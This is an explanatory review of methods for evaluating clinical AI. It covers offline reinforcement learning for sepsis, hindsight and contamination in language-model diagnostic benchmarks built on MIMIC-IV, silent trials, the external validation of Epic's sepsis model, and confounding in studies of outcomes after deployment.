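The design follows much of the earlier advice. Pei and colleagues know the exact probability that the policy assigns to each treatment, and its choices stay near the clinicians'. The team had to cap fewer extreme importance ratios than when the value model chose freely among all 25 treatments. But Pei and colleagues acknowledge that staying near the clinicians' choices doesn't guarantee enough records for every choice. The policy works in four-hour steps, and its 20 inputs are measurements and past treatment, so it can't account for what a doctor saw at the bedside. The two evaluation methods also use the same records, so their agreement can't rule out a bias that affects both.

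Another favourable study looked at when to start vasopressin, a second blood-pressure drug, in septic shock. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that fewer patients died in the hospital when their care matched the algorithm's advice, which was often to start earlier than doctors did. Outcomes were worse when doctors started even earlier than advised. The algorithm covers one drug and one main decision, a narrower question than the AI Clinician's, so many more patients should match its advice. The study still compares patients whose doctors chose differently, perhaps for reasons outside the record.

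### What a trial would have to randomise

Randomisation solves the problem of unrecorded reasons because chance, not the doctor's judgement, determines who receives which treatment. Patients with mottled skin then end up in similar numbers in both groups, whether or not anyone records the mottling. Researchers have rarely done this. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026 and found three that had tested a model prospectively in people. Two others used a simulated environment, and the remaining 45 relied on past records alone.

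What a trial can show depends on what it randomises. To test whether following the advice is better than usual care, researchers would randomly assign patients to one or the other, leaving doctors free to override the advice for safety. To test whether the system helps a hospital, they would randomise whether staff see the advice. Doctors would accept some of it and ignore the rest, and the result would depend on how they used it. A doctor who has seen the advice for one patient may apply what they learned to another whose advice is hidden, so this trial might have to randomise whole units or periods of time instead of individual patients.

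A third design would randomise individual decisions. When a doctor considers two doses acceptable, a computer would choose between them with known probabilities. Researchers could use the records to evaluate many policies, and they would not have to estimate the probabilities needed for importance sampling. The records would cover only doses that doctors consider acceptable, and with 18 decisions per patient, few patients' treatment would still match a given policy throughout.

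Either of the first two trials would have to be large. Suppose 22.5% of patients die under usual care, as in the AI Clinician's data, and following the advice would lower this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 4,200 patients in each group. If doctors who see the advice follow it for only half of patients, the expected difference halves, and the trial would need about 17,000 in each group.

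## Testing language models on stored clinical notes

Records of past care lack the outcomes of treatments that patients never received and the results of tests that nobody ordered. The missing test results matter when researchers use MIMIC-IV to evaluate large language models, which can read a patient's notes, ask for tests and propose a diagnosis. The most informative note, the discharge summary, is also a problem because doctors write it when they already know what was wrong with the patient.

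### How a record becomes a test case

To build such a test, researchers take the main discharge diagnosis from a completed hospital stay as the correct answer. They make an opening text from the discharge summary, either by copying its history section or by having a language model rewrite it as a short description of the patient on arrival. The model under test reads this text and requests examinations, blood tests or scans, and a program answers each request. When the model gives its final diagnosis, the researchers compare it with the recorded one, often using another language model as the judge.

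The best-known test of this kind is MIMIC-CDM (for "clinical decision making"), which Paul Hager and colleagues published in 2024. According to *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), it covers 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Of these, 957 had appendicitis, 648 cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 pancreatitis and 257 diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). Underscores replace every mention of the main diagnosis. The model starts with the patient's history. According to *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026), it gets examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports only if it requests them.

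Every patient in the test has one of four diseases, so the test can't show how often a model would diagnose appendicitis in someone with a harmless stomach ache. A model that always answered "appendicitis" would be right 40% of the time.

Some teams give the model all the information at once. *MedGuideX* (2026) does this with 250 cases of each disease, which tests whether a model can interpret a complete file but not whether it would have asked for the right scan. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, in which language models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible ones, which a doctor has to do first.

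### Scores since 2024

Hager and colleagues found in 2024 that language models diagnosed these patients less accurately than clinicians, according to *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They used general-purpose models without further training, and later teams have trained models specifically to choose diagnostic tests.

By 2026 the comparison with doctors had reversed, and AI systems were scoring higher. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) reports that MIRA, an AI agent working in a simulated hospital record system, diagnosed past cases more accurately than groups of physicians. The test used more than 500 emergency cases, and according to Nature Asia, MIRA questioned an AI-simulated patient whose answers matched the histories in the clinical notes. In October, according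 to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80% of a set of emergency cases, against 47% for physicians. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), says those cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency department records linked to MIMIC-IV.

These scores can't be compared directly because they come from different patients. Even when the patients are the same, the tests can differ. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) collected 873 MIMIC admissions covering 12 diseases, then dropped the more than one-third whose histories disclosed the diagnosis, leaving 548. The study then compared a new system with a later version of MIRA. The new system received the written history directly, while MIRA had to obtain it from an AI patient instructed to limit what it revealed about the emergency visit.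 This could account for part of any difference in their scores.

### Tests that nobody ordered

A model tested on stored clinical notes may reasonably request a test that the patient never had, such as an ultrasound for a patient whose appendicitis was found by CT scan. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that MIMIC-CDM lacks some tests for some patients.

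One way to test a model on stored notes is to replay the record, as MIMIC-CDM does. When the model requests a test, it gets the real result if there is one and otherwise learns that there is none. It therefore can't follow a plan that differs from the doctors', and the missing results can reveal which tests they didn't order. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of Microsoft's benchmark that answered "Not Available" to requests for missing results. The team dropped the phrase because it showed which requests departed from the original workup and discouraged valid alternatives.

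The second way is to simulate an answer. Nori and colleagues use a "gatekeeper", a language model that reads the whole case, including the final diagnosis, and invents a plausible result for any test the case doesn't mention. The model under test can't tell invented results from real ones. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and judged that none leaked the diagnosis. Their review could assess only whether an invented result was plausible, because nobody can know what the patient's real result would have been.

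Replaying a stored record gives the model real results, but only for tests the doctors ordered. A simulation lets the model order any test, but it has to invent results for tests that were never done, and part of the score then depends on those inventions. The gatekeeper that supplies results in a simulation may also hint at the correct answer if it knows it.

### Three routes for hindsight

In November 2026 Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tested that suspicion on MIMIC-IV. (This Zhu is not the one whose team compared the two SOFA scores.) They separated three routes by which knowledge of the outcome can reach the model under test:

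- The designers give the simulator the final diagnosis.
- The designers give the simulator the history from the discharge summary.
- The model under test reads an opening text that someone wrote with the outcome in mind.

The dataset includes emergency or urgent admissions and excludes injuries, mental disorders, transfers and patients whose diagnosis was known beforehand. It has one admission per patient and at most 600 for each of the 50 most common diagnosis groups, for a total of 27,489. About four fifths are for training, and the rest are split equally between validation and test sets. The simulator experiments used only 460 of the test cases.

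To look for hints in simulated blood results, they trained a statistical "judge" on real results to guess which of the 50 diagnoses a patient had. If a simulator were hinting, the judge should do better on its results than on real ones. They expressed the comparison as the share of the real signal that survives simulation:

share retained = (p for simulated results − 1/50) / (p for real results − 1/50)

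In one group of patients, the judge gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.264 with real results and 0.110 with simulated ones. Guessing would give 1/50, or 0.02. The real results therefore raised the probability 0.244 above guessing and the simulated ones raised it 0.090, so the simulator kept 37% of the signal.

Telling the simulator the diagnosis had a negligible effect. Across five simulators, it improved the judge's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, and simulated results were never more revealing than real ones. Giving the simulator the discharge history had a small but consistent effect. The type of simulator mattered more. DiagGym, a model trained on MIMIC-IV to predict results, kept about 72% of the signal. Language models that were only instructed to act as gatekeepers kept between 16% and 62%, depending on the model and the judge, so their invented blood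 tests were less informative than real ones.

Zhu and colleagues registered the hypothesis, the measure and the pass mark for each of these tests before running it. Five of the tests concerned the simulator, and none met its pass mark. One of the five is uninformative because it compared the scores of an AI agent that received simulated blood results but made little use of blood results in general. The agent scored 20.7% with real results and 19.6% with none, so hints in the simulated results could not have helped it much.

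A stronger agent did use the results in eight groups of diagnoses that doctors usually establish from blood and urine tests, such as kidney failure and urinary infection. There the correct diagnosis was among its top five answers 8.0 percentage points more often with a fully informed gatekeeper than with real results, possibly because the gatekeeper makes patients too typical. When a patient's real result was normal but most patients with the disease have an abnormal one, the gatekeeper returned the abnormal value 61% of the time. This finding rests on 175 cases that Zhu and colleagues picked out afterwards, so it needs further testing, but it suggests that a simulator can distort scores without naming the disease.

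### The opening text

The third route mattered far more. Zhu and colleagues prepared several versions of the same 1,053 test cases. The arrival version gave the patient's sex, the triage nurse's record (complaint, vital signs, pain and urgency) and any history from before the admission listed in the notes, such as past illnesses and allergies. For the benchmark version, a language model summarized the discharge record following DiagGym's published instructions. The summaries also had to pass a filter meant to catch any that gave away the diagnosis. The last version was the history section of the discharge summary. Four open language models chose one of the 50 diagnosis groups for each case without asking for any tests.

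| Share of diagnoses correct | Arrival version | Benchmark summary | Discharge history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 25.4% | 39.7% | 45.3% |
| Four models, diagnosis names deleted | 21.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| Four models, 1,091 other patients | 25.0% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Six agents that could request tests | 30.7% | 37.9% | 43.2% |

Deleting diagnosis names lowered every score but left the gap unchanged. The texts contain other clues, such as "melena" (black stools), which points to bleeding in the gut, and "flatus", which doctors tend to mention when they suspect a blocked bowel. The benchmark summaries raised accuracy most for diseases that a scan or procedure usually confirms, including by 48 percentage points for blocked bowels. They didn't help with nausea and vomiting, where the complaint is itself the diagnosis.

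Replacing names with a marker, as MIMIC-CDM does with underscores, can add a clue to the disease. A simple word-based classifier was right on 49.1% of the benchmark summaries before masking and 52.5% after, probably because the number and position of the markers differ between diseases. Whether names were marked or deleted made little difference to the language models' results.

The third row of the table shows the only registered test that passed, and Zhu and colleagues registered it only after they had found the gap in the first set of patients. An earlier registered test of the benchmark summaries had failed. It compared the probabilities that two classifiers gave to the correct diagnosis, one using the summary and the other using only the patient's complaint. The first classifier was right 13.4 percentage points more often, but the probabilities were almost equal because it was badly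 calibrated and gave low probabilities even to its correct answers. Zhu and colleagues still report the test as a failure.

The six agents in the last row could request up to eight examinations and received real results. All of them scored higher on the benchmark text, but their ranking barely changed, with only one of the 15 pairs switching places. A test with hindsight in its text may therefore still be useful for choosing between models, though its scores are weak evidence of accuracy at the bedside. The agents had 7 to 72 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the leading commercial models, and they differed widely in ability, so the ranking might be less stable among systems of similar strength.

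### Why the gap is an upper bound

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented patient. The arrival version describes a 68-year-old woman with weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure and a history of osteoarthritis. The summary adds that she has had black, tarry stools for two days and takes ibuprofen every day, which together suggest bleeding in the gut. A doctor could have learned both details by asking her, in which case it is fair to give them to the model. But whoever wrote the summary may have picked them out of a longer conversation because the bleeding had already been established.

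MIMIC-IV has no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the arrival version lacks what a doctor would learn by asking about the present illness. The gap of 14.2 percentage points between the arrival version and the benchmark summary could therefore come from hindsight, ordinary history-taking, or both, and MIMIC-IV can't show how much comes from each.

The bound could in principle be too low, because the past illnesses in the arrival version come from the discharge summary and may also reflect hindsight. Some diagnosis is named in 32% of the arrival versions. But the models scored almost the same, 25.2%, when they saw only the patient's sex and complaint, so the extra material can't have revealed much. The gap also depends on the wording of the instructions. With a different prompt, one model's gap fell from 14.9 to 10.0 percentage points.

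### Notes in the order that staff wrote them

A cleaner design uses notes written during the stay. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) ordered the notes from each of 702 admissions chronologically and chose a random moment before discharge. A language model that saw only the notes up to that moment wrote questions about what might happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis. The same model then answered them from the later notes. The models being tested estimated the probability of each event from the earlier notes alone.

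On 500 held-out questions, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.795, and an open model that Turtel and colleagues had trained on the other questions had 0.799. The difference is too small to matter, especially since the 500 questions probably come from only about 50 admissions. Many of the questions are also about what staff will do, so a good score partly reflects skill at predicting doctors' actions. However, the models read only text written before the moment of prediction, provided the times on the notes are correct.

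The design needs MIMIC-III, because MIMIC-IV lacks nursing notes and doctors' progress notes.

A hospital can run a better test with its own records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital behind MIMIC-IV. They gave an OpenAI model real emergency cases and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or nearly correct 67% of the time and the physicians 55%. This gap is much smaller than the one in Microsoft's emergency test, but the models, patients and grading all differed, so the comparison can't show how much of Microsoft's larger margin, if any, came from hindsight.

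### Text the model may have seen before

A language model may reproduce the answer to a test case that was in its training text, a problem researchers call contamination. MIMIC-IV's data use agreement restricts who may receive the records, and careful teams follow it. Zhu and colleagues ran every model on their own server, and Turtel and colleagues used only services that met the terms. But thousands of publications cite MIMIC-IV, and some of the models trained on it are public. A model trained on text about MIMIC-CDM could have learned that the answer is always one of four diseases, even if its training text included none of the records.

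There is little direct evidence on whether language models have memorised these notes. Zhu and colleagues tested DiagGym, which was certainly trained on MIMIC-IV. If it had memorised its training patients, its simulated results should have been closer to the truth for them than for new patients. It kept 72% of the signal on their cases, some of which it may have trained on, and 70% on 225 cases that its developers had held out. This is no sign of memorisation, but the two sets contain different patients, and the margins of error are more than 10 percentage points either way. DiagGym is also a small open model, so it is a poor guide to what the largest commercial models have memorised.

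Language model developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can only probe for it, for example by giving a model the opening lines of a record and checking whether it continues word for word. If it does, it must have seen the text, but failure proves little, since a model can retain the gist of a case without the wording. The test also requires sending MIMIC text to the company that runs the model, which is possible only where the agreement allows it. Researchers usually guard against this problem by testing on recent cases, but MIMIC-IV ends in 2022. The MIMIC-IV team could run a better test on the patients it withholds from the dataset.

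### Microsoft's journal cases

Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science* also tested MAI-DxO on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which are not part of MIMIC. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult textbooks and search the internet. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives 22% for physicians without those aids.

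In Nori and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the second picks tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth tracks the cost, and the fifth checks for errors. In one case, involving a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, the panel's questions covered drinking hand sanitiser. A cheap test confirmed it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis for $795. The same model without the panel treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

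Hindsight in the text is unlikely to explain a lead of 47 percentage points. In the preprint, the physicians started from the same short description and questioned the same gatekeeper, so they had access to the same clues, though a model may be quicker to pick up clues in wording. Having seen the cases in training would help only the model. Nori and colleagues checked for this by holding out the 56 newest cases, most of which the journal had published after the models' training data ended, and performance held up on them. That check covered the models of mid-2025. IT之家 reports that the best results in the *Science* study came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which may have trained on later text.

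The journal cases show that a language model can gather and combine written evidence about rare diseases far better than a generalist working alone. They are much weaker evidence about ordinary patients, because editors choose difficult, instructive cases, and each has a confirmed diagnosis. None of the patients is healthy or has a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would find a disease that isn't there. The comparison also included no specialists, although in practice a generalist would refer such patients to them.

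MAI-DxO scored 80% on emergency cases, which partly answers this objection because those patients had more common problems. But those cases come from MIMIC-IV's emergency records, so Zhu and colleagues' question about how much the opening text reveals applies to them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes. Microsoft has arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

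## Running a model on live patients, and its effect on care

A hospital that moves a model from stored cases to real patients, as Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan to do with MAI-DxO, can learn three things that no stored dataset contains: whether the model computes the same scores from live data, whether staff act on the scores, and whether patients fare better as a result. A model can succeed on one and fail on the next, and each needs a different kind of study.

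### How a silent trial works

A silent trial tests whether a model performs as well on live data as it did on retrospective data. Before the trial starts, the team fixes the model's weights, its inputs, the alert threshold and the analysis. It then connects the model to the hospital's data feed. At scheduled times, such as six every morning, the model scores each patient from whatever data the feed holds at that moment. The software stores each score with its time, and ideally a copy of the inputs used, but shows nothing to the staff. Once the patients' outcomes are known, the team labels them by the same rule as in the retrospective test, calculates the same measures and compares the two sets of results.

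*AI as an intervention* (2025) points out that a team can observe natural differences from the training conditions without putting patients at risk, because the hidden output can't change anyone's treatment.

 

A retrospective test uses the finished record, so it misses three faults that a silent trial exposes. An input can arrive late, such as a potassium result that reaches the laboratory system after the model has made its prediction. An input can be missing because the feed has failed or the hospital never connected that source. The live system can also code an input differently from the archive, so that the model receives a ward or drug name that was not in its training data.

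### The same year, extracted twice

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues measured how much such faults reduce a model's performance. Their model predicts each day whether a patient at the University of Michigan's hospital will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. It is a regression with 8,070 yes-or-no inputs, trained on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017.

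The retrospective data came from the university's research warehouse, a database that receives copies of the hospital's records between a day and a week after staff enter them. That is too slow for a daily prediction, so the team built a second feed that delivered data on medications, vital signs and ward locations within eight hours. The model ran on this live feed from July 2020 to June 2021, and only the researchers saw its scores. Afterward, they extracted the same patients' records from the warehouse and ran the same model on them.

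| Data | Hospital stays | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, from the warehouse | 25,341 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, live | 26,864 | 0.767 | 0.189 |
| 2020–21, from the warehouse afterwards | 26,864 | 0.783 | 0.186 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. The third row lets the team split the drop in AUROC into a part due to the passing year and a part due to the live feed:

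0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011

The later patients were slightly easier to rank, even though the year fell in the covid-19 pandemic, and the whole loss in ranking performance came from the data feed. Nearly all of the deterioration in the Brier score, however, came from the change of year, so the model's probabilities became less accurate over time while its ranking did not.

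The good retrospective result held up in live use, but the measured change in performance is imprecise. Only 188 patients caught the infection during the live year, and the 95% interval for the overall drop runs from −0.033 to 0.056, which includes both a small gain and a loss larger than the typical one at a new hospital. The positive predictive value fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. The model also ran in the hospital that built it, with its developers watching the feed, which is a much easier test than installing a model trained on MIMIC-IV at another hospital.

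The inputs differed far more than the scores. Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% had different values in the live and warehouse versions on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences mattered, Ötles and colleagues used data from the first half of the year and replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version. Replacing the patients' medication history raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, and no other group raised it by more than 0.005.

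Medication data are unstable because doctors cancel and change orders, which also changes the start and end dates. The team therefore used records of doses given instead of doses ordered. Flags that mark a laboratory result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. The live and warehouse routes also translated ward locations differently, which the team could fix by using the same code for both. The live system failed to run on 10 of 356 days. In 46 hospital stays, the live and warehouse scores differed by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of those stays included many days when the live system was down.

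MIMIC-IV corresponds to the warehouse version of the data. It has no second copy of the same patients' data as the hospital's systems showed it at the time, so nobody can calculate a difference like the 0.016 for a model tested on it.

### Larger drops

Some models perform much worse on live patients than in earlier tests. *The silent trial* describes one that detects obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney swollen because urine can't drain, in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 before the trial to 0.50 during it, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages and the mix of left and right obstructed kidneys had changed, and that the images came in a new format. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two independent sets of silent-trial patients. A team that adjusts its model after seeing the live results has used those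 patients for development, so it needs new ones for a fair test.

A live system may also be unable to supply the inputs the model was built on. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts death in hospital after surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The original used 58 inputs and had an AUROC of 0.925. Each input needed its own connection to a live database with limited capacity, so the team cut them to 32. Most of the inputs it removed were timestamps that hardly affected the predictions. It also had to drop the procedure code and the case number, which didn't exist until after the operation. The original model was meant to advise doctors before surgery but had been using information from afterwards.

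The version that ran from May 2021 to December 2023 had an AUROC of 0.87. Wingert and colleagues attribute most of the drop in performance to the missing inputs and to the patients, who were all inpatients at the university's higher-acuity hospital, whereas the original test also included outpatients. They didn't rerun the 58-input model on the new patients, so the two causes can't be separated. The new model had a higher AUROC than the anaesthetists' own five-level rating of how ill a patient is (0.87 against 0.81), but almost the same area under the precision–recall curve (0.111 against 0.103). At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, about one in 17 flagged patients died.

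### The Epic Sepsis Model

Most hospitals that use a prediction model buy it or receive it with their record software. The best-documented case is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of more than 325 million patients. In 2018 Epic released the first version, a regression that recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

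Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Ötles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63, well below Epic's own figures of 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the flagged hospitalisations, 843 (12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

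Even that overstates how much the alerts could help, because doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients. Only 183 of them, or one in 38 of all flagged patients, had not received timely antibiotics.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure comes from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after staff had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but answered a less useful question. The drop therefore reflects a new hospital, a new outcome and a stricter time cut-off for scores, and the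 study can't show how much each contributed.

The model's performance also varied between hospitals. A later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72, using figures that the study's researchers supplied. The AUROCs were lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of patients) and highest at the two with the least (under 5%). IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports the researchers' explanation that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness when patients are sicker. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several diseases at once. These factors are hard to tell apart with only nine hospitals, since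 a large referral centre tends to have all of them.

Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and compared the results with the company's figures.

| Epic tool | Epic's AUROC | AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
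| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 (one study) |

The two tools that maintained their performance predict events that are fairly easy to define, while the sepsis model depends on a disputed label. The end-of-life comparison looks worse than it should because two of its three studies included only cancer patients, who are harder to rank by risk than a mixed population. The third study, of 215,731 older adults, found 0.82. The sepsis average depends heavily on one study, which supplied nine of the eleven sites. Epic told TechTarget that the studies mostly covered its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model adapts to each hospital.

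That second version dates from 2022. It uses boosted decision trees, and each hospital tunes it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 health organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the two on 227,091 encounters at the four health systems where the new version scored 0.82 to 0.92. The hospitals had switched their alerts to the new version and left the old one running silently. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84, and it scored lower than the new one at every site.

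This comparison may slightly favour the new version, because staff could see its alerts. Sepsis-3 counts only patients who had a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help a patient meet the definition, and the model then appears to have predicted the case. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. Staff had already been receiving alerts from the old model.

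### Alerts, lead time and what staff do

A model with an AUROC of 0.92 still gives a hospital many false alerts. To compare the four systems, the researchers set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The last row below gives the approximate number of flagged encounters per day in each study period, counting each encounter once.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (six hospitals) | MetroHealth |
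|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC before staff first responded | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead over staff, cases caught | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |
| Flagged encounters a day | about 50 | about 10 | about 75 | about 14 |

The same threshold catches different shares of cases at different hospitals. If Michigan adopted Emory's score of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. The ranking of the sites also depends on the measure, as it did for Sepsis Watch in Ohio. MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

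Counting each encounter once understates the number of alerts, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and a patient whose score stays high can keep setting them off. When the researchers judged every score separately by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced their number but did not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

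The most encouraging finding is how well the new model predicts before staff act. The researchers removed predictions made after staff first ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture, much as Kamran and colleagues had done for the first version. This lowered the new model's AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.15 for the first version, likely in part because the first version used antibiotic orders as an input.

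The hours in the table, however, cover only patients the model caught, and they are counted from the first time the score crossed the threshold. At Oregon, a quarter of these patients had scores that crossed it more than 81 hours before their sepsis began. A warning more than three days early probably reflects general frailty rather than a detected infection.

Missing blood counts also limit the model's benefit. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour of care without a complete blood count, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. They made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% to 20% elsewhere. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A retrospective team that filled in missing blood counts with a typical value would not have noticed this limit.

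Simple tools can give earlier warnings than AI models. TechTarget reports a study at five hospitals in which the first Epic model warned later and missed more cases than SOFA and SIRS, a checklist of signs of inflammation. The Epic model was more accurate at higher thresholds.

Staff may not respond to an alert even when it is early. At UCLA, patients whom the surgical model rated as high risk appeared on a list in the record system, and about ten anaesthetists who took turns covering urgent cases were asked to check it. A voluntary survey attached to each case had a response rate of 9.4%. Respondents reported assessing 260 cases and acting on 35 of them, for example by ordering more tests or recommending a particular anaesthetic. The anaesthetists may have acted on many more cases without filling in the survey. But Wingert and colleagues think the pilot probably had little clinical value,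 partly because, as is usual with mortality models, a high predicted risk of death often doesn't point to a particular treatment.

### Whether patients fare better

The largest study of a deployed sepsis alert, published in 2022, followed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) as it monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they had received antibiotics. It compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for severity of illness, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with quick confirmation (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of about 14.3% with quick confirmation and 17.6% without it.

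This design does not establish that TREWS saved lives. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones, not hospitals that have the system with hospitals that don't. Nobody assigned the quick responses at random either. Suppose the response has no effect at all, and 1,000 flagged patients are of two types:

| | Typical signs of sepsis | Confusing signs |
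|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 400 |
| Death rate, whatever the response | 10% | 25% |
| Share confirmed within three hours | 80% | 40% |
| Confirmed patients (deaths) | 480 (48) | 160 (40) |
| Other patients (deaths) | 120 (12) | 240 (60) |

Of the 640 patients with a quick response, 88 (14%) die, compared with 72 (20%) of the other 360. Quick confirmation seems to prevent deaths only because staff find it easier to confirm the patients who were likely to survive. Adjustment can remove this difference between patients only as far as the record captures it, and the record may leave out how confusing a patient looked, as it left out the mottled skin in the vasopressor example.

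The bias can also make a system look worse than it is. At UCLA, flagged patients whose anaesthetists took action had longer stays and more complications than those whose anaesthetists did not, presumably because anaesthetists acted on the sickest. Wingert and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion from this, and the same caution applies when a comparison favours a system.

Before-and-after studies avoid comparing quick with slow responders, but they assume that nothing else changed. Wingert and colleagues used a stronger form, an interrupted time series. They estimated the trend in monthly deaths before the list was introduced, then tested for a break in that trend when the list started and when it ended. They found no significant change in either the high-risk group or all surgical inpatients. Since few clinicians seem to have used the list, this result is little evidence of what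 the model could achieve if they did.

Sepsis alerts are particularly hard to evaluate in such studies because they can change who counts as a sepsis patient. If a hospital has 1,000 sepsis patients a year and 150 die, its sepsis death rate is 15%. It then installs an alert, and doctors take cultures and give antibiotics to 200 more people who are only mildly ill. Four of them die, as they would have without the alert. The hospital now records 154 deaths among 1,200 sepsis patients, so its death rate has fallen to 12.8% although the alert saved no lives. Counting deaths among all admitted patients avoids this problem but dilutes any real effect.

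Randomisation deals with both problems. The trial of the model based on nursing records randomised groups of patients, so its results support the claim that the model reduced patient deterioration. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* was not designed to measure outcomes, but it cites a randomised test, led by one of its own authors, of a sepsis warning for doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department. The aim was to get antibiotics to patients sooner, an effect on care that a trial can detect with far fewer patients than it would need to detect a change in deaths.

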